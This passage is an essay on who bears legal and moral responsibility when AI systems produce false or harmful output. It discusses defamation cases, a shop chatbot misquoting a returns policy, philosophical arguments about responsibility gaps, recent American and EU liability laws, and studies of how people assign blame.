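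The model's account of a plot inside Google is poor evidence on its own. Starbuck's whole case is that the model generates false, damaging stories about people and companies, and this may be another one. A chat model trained on many accusations of bias in technology companies can easily produce a confession when asked for one. Google's internal emails and complaint records would be far better evidence. Adams's ruling is still defensible, because Starbuck can obtain those records only if the case continues.

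None of this mattered in Munich, because under German law a court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault. Fault matters only for compensation. This division is useful for generated text because a company that didn't know about an accusation may have a good argument against paying for past harm, but no comparable argument for being allowed to repeat the accusation.

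### The maker, the shop and the customer who repeats it

In the Munich case, Google both made the model and displayed its output under its own name. Often one company makes the model and another displays its output. Suppose the shop rents a chat model from a software company, and the model generates a false statement to a customer that a rival shop sells stolen kettles. The customer posts this in a neighbourhood group with 3,000 members, and the rival loses business.

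The software company trained the model but has probably never heard of the rival. It would be hard to show that the company was careless about this sentence, unless it knew that its model tended to accuse businesses of crimes and did nothing. The Munich court blamed Google because only Google could influence the system. That reasoning applies to how the software company trained the model, but not to how the shop decided what the model may discuss.

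The shop put the model on its website and could have confined it to questions about the shop's own products. The shop can't treat the chatbot as an unrelated party under the reasoning of Rivers and the court in Hamm. An American shop could argue, as Google can't, that the model's maker was "another" provider of the accusation, so section 230 protects the shop. That argument gets weaker the more the shop shaped the answer. If the shop had told the model to explain why customers should avoid the rival, it would have helped to create the accusation.

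The customer is the only person who read the sentence before it reached the neighbourhood. She chose to pass it on, and under the ordinary law of defamation, someone who repeats an accusation is responsible for it along with whoever made it first. She should have done what Riehl did when he checked the story about Walters and left it unpublished. The shop can't object that she ought to have known better if its own chat window gave her good reason to believe the answer, but the rival can fairly complain about both the shop and the customer.

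American law may nevertheless shield her from liability. Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them, and in Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006) California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had posted someone else's article online. If the accusation counts as information that the shop or the software company provided, a customer who pastes it into the group unchanged may be immune, even though she read it and they did not. If she writes "I've found out that they sell stolen kettles", she risks liability because the words are her own.

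## Whether unpredictable output leaves no one responsible

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's answer, and a Munich court held Google responsible for accusations that nobody at Google had foreseen. Some philosophers argue that blaming people in such cases may be unfair, because nobody deserves blame for machine output that nobody could have predicted.

Matthias gave the best-known version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with how we ordinarily divide responsibility for simple products. An owner who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Instructions, including the unwritten ones everybody knows for candles, let the owner know what to expect and so transfer control from the manufacturer to the owner.

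Matthias thinks machines that learn upset this arrangement. Suppose the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lifts have changed their own settings since it installed them. The people who run the building only used the lifts as intended.

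The full argument goes like this:

1. People are to blame for a result only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. The makers and users of a learning system lack that knowledge and control.
3. The system itself is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
4. Therefore, when the system does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

Matthias spends most of his paper on the claim about makers and users. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix any error in it. The author of an expert system can still read the stored rules. With a neural network, people can only run test cases and watch the results, and if the network keeps learning while in use, those results may soon be out of date. Matthias leaves the machine's own status aside, so the claim that it cannot deserve blame comes mostly from later writers.

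He also treats moral and legal responsibility largely as one subject. His conclusion is too strong for law, because a legislature can make someone pay without blaming them. His argument is a stronger objection to blaming someone than to holding them legally liable.

### The argument applied to the 90 days

With autocomplete, the claim about makers and users is plainly false. The clerk could see "90" on his screen and could have changed it.

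Matthias would hold people responsible for an ordinary program like the returns table, but he also writes that a responsible person must know "the particular facts" surrounding the action. Whoever typed 90 thought they had typed 30. If responsibility required actual knowledge, nobody would be responsible for the table either, and there would be a responsibility gap even without a learning machine. Matthias must therefore mean that people can be responsible for what they could have found out, and someone at the shop could have found the mistake by reading the table.

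The claim about makers and users is true of the chat model only if foresight means foreseeing the particular sentence. Nobody could have predicted that this customer would get this sentence, but the shop could easily have predicted that some customer would eventually get a wrong returns period, as the work of Kalai and colleagues on invented facts implies. This premise changes between the three versions, but the other two stay the same, since nobody would think of blaming a lookup table or a suggestion in grey text.

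Matthias rejected this reply in a footnote. He wrote that statistics are no help in assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will. This seems wrong. Suppose a restaurant serves wild mushrooms picked by an amateur who identifies them correctly 97 per cent of the time. The cook doesn't know which plate will make somebody ill, but is still to blame when one does.

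Chat models also differ from the machines that worried Matthias most, which go on learning after their makers have sold them. A chat model's internal numbers usually stay fixed as it answers customers, so the shop can test the same model that its customers will use, at least until the provider replaces it. But the shop can't tell from those numbers what the model will say about returns, so Matthias's point about opacity still applies.

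### Blame for switching it on

The restaurant was at fault for serving the mushrooms at all. Likewise, people who cannot control what a chat model writes still decide whether to install it, what to connect it to and how long to leave it running. A manager who put an untested model on the returns page acted carelessly before any customer asked a question.

Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". A defender of the gap can explain why with the example of two shops that install the same model with the same lack of care. In one shop the model misleads a customer, and in the other it happens never to get the question. Both managers took the same risk, so if they are blamed for the risk, they deserve equal blame. The $400 loss then has no special connection to the manager whose customer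 suffered it.

This puzzle is much older than computers. Two drivers may be equally drunk, but only one hits a pedestrian. Most people blame that driver more, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether they should.

The defender has a better case if the shop was careful. Suppose it gave the model the correct policy, tested it on 5,000 questions about returns, found no errors and checked a sample of replies every day, but the model still told one customer they had 90 days. It is hard to say what the staff should have done differently, so perhaps nobody is to blame. The responsibility gap is still much smaller than Matthias suggested, because it doesn't cover everyone who uses an unpredictable system.

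Matthias would add that we cannot avoid such risks. He argues that tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complicated for simple programs, and that most people would not want to give them up. This may be true of exploring Mars, but a shop can state a 30-day returns policy with a simple table. If it prefers a chat model because customers like talking to it, or because it costs less than a clerk, it cannot use necessity as an excuse when the model gets the number of days wrong.

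### Answering for what one could not foresee

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the idea that all responsibility requires foresight. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still think the driver had behaved appallingly if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

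Kiener concludes that the driver is *answerable*. The parents have a right to hear from him how it happened and what care he took, and he owes it to them to acknowledge his part in it. In Kiener's view, someone is answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He supports this with legal philosopher John Gardner's observation that a reason doesn't disappear because we failed to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.

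This can produce too many responsible people instead of too few. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must both answer for it. A larger number of contributors may affect how strong each person's obligation to answer is, but it doesn't remove the obligation.

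The shop manager who installed the chat model and the engineers who trained it could both owe the customer an account of the 90 days. The shop is the obvious place to start because it was obliged to describe its own policy correctly.

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. He holds that people answer for what reflects their judgement, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. The driver has no reason to endorse the accident and nothing to change next time. On this view, a driver who visits the parents shows decency but does not fulfil a responsibility.

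Kiener's argument is stronger, since the parents could fairly resent a driver who refused to speak to them. But his answer fills a different gap from the one Matthias described. The driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took care, and a careful shop could do the same. The customer could also get an explanation without getting the $400 refund. Kiener acknowledges that dealing with so many answerable people is difficult in practice. The shop can refer the customer to the software company, which can refer the customer back to the shop.

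### Several gaps

If answering and deserving blame are different, then "nobody is responsible" can mean different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four:

- *Culpability*: nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- *Moral accountability*: people can't explain their actions to each other, as when the customer asks the manager why the reply gave 90 days and she has no idea.
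- *Public accountability*: officials can't explain their decisions to the public, for instance because a private company's model made the recommendations.
- *Active responsibility*: the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to do so.

These gaps can appear separately. When the returns table gives a wrong number, the manager can open it and show the customer the mistake, so there is no gap in moral accountability. There may still be a gap in culpability if the typing error was an innocent slip and checking the table was nobody's job. With the chat model, the manager may be plainly to blame for installing it untested but unable to explain why it produced "90", so the gap is in moral accountability instead.

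Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that gaps in culpability existed before machines could learn. In a large bureaucracy, each of 50 people may do something small and excusable that contributes to a disaster. Opaque software makes such excuses more common.

Matthias could object that this does not close his own gap. Better records might help the manager explain the reply, and training might teach her to test software, but neither can make anybody blameworthy for a reply already sent. He would be right, but distinguishing the gaps is still useful because three of them have practical remedies, which a shop might overlook if it thought the whole problem was insoluble. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and argues that the usual concept is defective and should be replaced with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

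### Whether there is a gap at all

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), think that our everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough for these cases. On this view, anyone who took an unreasonable risk is to blame, but if everybody behaved reasonably, the harm was an accident and nobody should be blamed. Matthias similarly says that when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society pays for the loss.

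But an accident with a chat model differs from a sandstorm because the shop saves money by using the model. It is therefore unfair to leave the loss with the customer, even if everyone took care. That is a good reason to make the shop pay, but it is not a reason to blame anyone.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms and that some of our practices, such as objecting to what someone does, correcting them and restricting them, could apply to the machine itself. This would challenge the premise that the system cannot take the blame. But correcting a machine, as when the shop retrains its model for quoting 90 days, is more like repairing it than blaming it, because the machine will not regret what it did.

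Others accept that gaps exist but worry less about them. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* raises two challenges for pessimists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome, because handing certain painful choices to machines can spare people a burden. That may be true when a hospital has one bed and two dying patients, but it has little relevance to a returns desk, where answering a customer is not a painful choice.

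Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about opaque medical AI, propose that people voluntarily take some responsibility for harm they are not strictly to blame for. A shop could promise to honour whatever its chat model tells customers about returns. Good businesses already do something similar when they replace a parcel the courier lost. But the shops most likely to make this promise are probably not the ones whose customers need it, so the law cannot rely on shops to volunteer.

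### Legal standards that do without a mind

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when a program does the work. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that a company might escape such rules by using software that has no intentions. They propose *objective* standards, which compare conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person, regardless of what anyone knew or intended.

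Ayres and Balkin would place the duty to reduce a program's risks on the people and companies that design and use it, not on the program itself. They also think that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. If a customer could expect a competent clerk to check the returns policy before answering, a shop that used a chat model instead would owe the customer at least the same care. Despite the paper's title, this argument doesn't depend on whether the model is an agent in any philosophical sense.

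Objective standards also help with *vicarious liability*, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Applying the rule directly to software is difficult because the employee must first have done something wrong, often by being careless, and a program can't be careless in the ordinary sense. A court could instead ask whether the reply would have been careless if a clerk had written it. A clerk who told a customer 90 days without checking would have been careless, so the shop would pay.

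Under that approach, the careful shop would be liable too, because the court would judge the reply and not the testing. In practice this is close to strict liability, which closes the gap in compensation completely. The rule is sensible for a shop's statements about its own terms but harsh for a general-purpose chat app, and the Hangzhou court refused to apply it to one.

Neither rule identifies anyone who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "legal solutionism" for the assumption that changing the liability rules is enough. A shop that pays every claim but never investigates why the model keeps producing "90" still has a gap in active responsibility.

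### California and Utah

Two American states have passed laws to stop defendants from blaming an automated system. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section has been in force since 1 January 2026.

California's lawmakers prohibited this defence when, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), no defendant had yet won with it. The analysis gives Air Canada's attempt as an example. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text meets much of that objection by still allowing evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the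 fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The legal rule may be narrower than it sounds. The shop cannot argue that the chat model misled the customer on its own. But it can argue that it tested the model thoroughly and could not have foreseen the reply, which is the legal form of Matthias's claim about makers and users. The law therefore stops defendants from shifting responsibility to the machine, but a court could still find that no human was at fault, in which case the customer could lose a negligence claim.

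Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), anyone accused of breaching certain consumer-protection statutes cannot use as a defence that generative AI "made the violative statement". Utah first adopted the rule in the Utah Code (2024), then replaced it through the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025). Lawmakers amended the section again in 2026. The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) schedules the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act for repeal in July 2027, but that Act is a separate chapter, so the rule about statements should survive.

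The rule applies only to statutes that Utah's consumer-protection division enforces, so it would not decide a defamation claim. It also covers only systems that simulate human conversation and produce "non-scripted outputs" with little or no human oversight. The shop's chat model fits that definition, but the returns program doesn't, because somebody wrote its sentence in advance, and neither does autocomplete with a clerk in charge. Excluding scripted programs would matter little in most cases, since a shop could not escape responsibility under ordinary law by blaming its own lookup table. But the chatbot in the Air Canada case may have followed a script, in which case Utah's rule would not have covered it.

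Utah law describes some deceptive practices as knowing or intentional, so although the shop couldn't blame the model, it could still reply that nobody there knew about the sentence. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would help here, but Utah's rule does not adopt them.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for harm that defective products cause. It leaves other claims, such as those based on contract or fault, to national law. The directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU countries must adopt it by then, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

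The European Union now counts software as a product, even if customers only use it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But it does not count information as a product. The new rules also limit individuals' compensation to certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, property damage and lost data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm the agent causes to people, but not for their financial losses.

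So the rules will not help the customer who missed a $400 refund or a publisher that loses business because of a false accusation.

The law is less clear when a statement injures somebody. Kiener mentions that Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. If a child did so and was burned, Amazon could rely on a 2021 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, made under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader hurt herself. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

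The child's family could reasonably answer that a newspaper column is a fixed text that somebody wrote, while Alexa is software that selects or composes a reply. On this view, the defect was in software that offers dangerous suggestions to children, and the sentence was only a result of that defect. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a manufacturer could be liable if its software injured someone by moving a robot's arm but not by giving an instruction. No court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

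The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over whether to revive such rules. For now, most claims in Europe about statements depend on national law, as the Munich publisher's did.

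### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people blame both humans and machines, but not always in sensible proportions. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described imaginary accidents in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

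An AI system's output can also make the person using it seem more at fault. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a case about a doctor who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed version, about 56 per cent thought the doctor had failed in his duty when he worked without AI, compared with about 73 per cent when an AI system had spotted the bleed and he had disagreed with it, and 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too.

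Those jurors had some reason for their judgement, since a correct warning gives a doctor a better chance to decide correctly. But the result also gives doctors a reason to agree with the machine even when they doubt it. A clerk who expects more blame for overruling a chat model than for passing on its mistakes has the same incentive.

When an AI suggests the text, blame can instead shift from the person to the AI. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung had people chat through either an ordinary messaging app or one that offered AI-written replies. When a conversation went badly, participants who used the AI version assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person. Customers may likewise blame a clerk less for sending a bad suggestion. But the shop would be wrong to count on this, because customers can forgive a strained conversation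 more easily than a lost $400.

People may choose a machine that accepts vague instructions so that they feel less responsible for what it does. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, paid participants more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and around three-quarters were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a program to follow. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit and let the machine work out the rest. The experiment measured cheating, not blame, but it suggests that people may have a dishonest reason for choosing such a system. For example, a shop may tell its chat model to "keep refunds low" because it would rather not know how the model does so.

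### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when a complicated automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. But while a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, the operator takes the blame and protects the system and the company that built it.

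One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot switched itself off and returned control to the pilots. They became confused, pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. The pilots made mistakes, but automation had done most of the flying, which left them little practice for the emergency in which they had to take over. Blaming only "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed the system that way.

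The same thing could happen at the shop. After the complaint about the 90 days, the manager announces that a person will approve every reply from the chat model. She gives the job to one employee, who receives 400 replies an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each. The employee can't see the returns table, and her targets are based on how many replies she clears. A week later she approves another reply with "90 days" in it. The shop tells the customer that a member of staff was responsible and gives the employee a written warning.

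The person who approves the model's messages is a poor candidate for blame by Matthias's own first premise, because she had neither the knowledge nor the control that blame requires. Placing her between the model and the customer therefore only seems to close his responsibility gap. The clerk with the autocomplete program is easier to blame, because he had the policy at hand and time to check it. That difference would shrink if his shop also rushed him through hundreds of emails.

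Matthias saw that human checking has limits. His example is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, where an expert who could check every diagnosis would make the machine unnecessary. He adds that supervision may be impossible for economic reasons. At the shop, though, it would be "impossible" only in the sense that proper checking costs more than the manager wants to spend, and she can answer for that decision.

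Review can still work if the shop designs it around what a person can do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend *meaningful human control*, which requires systems to fit the reasons and abilities of the people involved. The shop could send harmless replies unchecked and hold back only those that mention a deadline or a sum of money for an employee to check. If there were 20 of these an hour, she would have three minutes for each. With the returns table open beside her and permission to stop a reply, she could fairly take some of the blame if she missed another mistaken "90 days".
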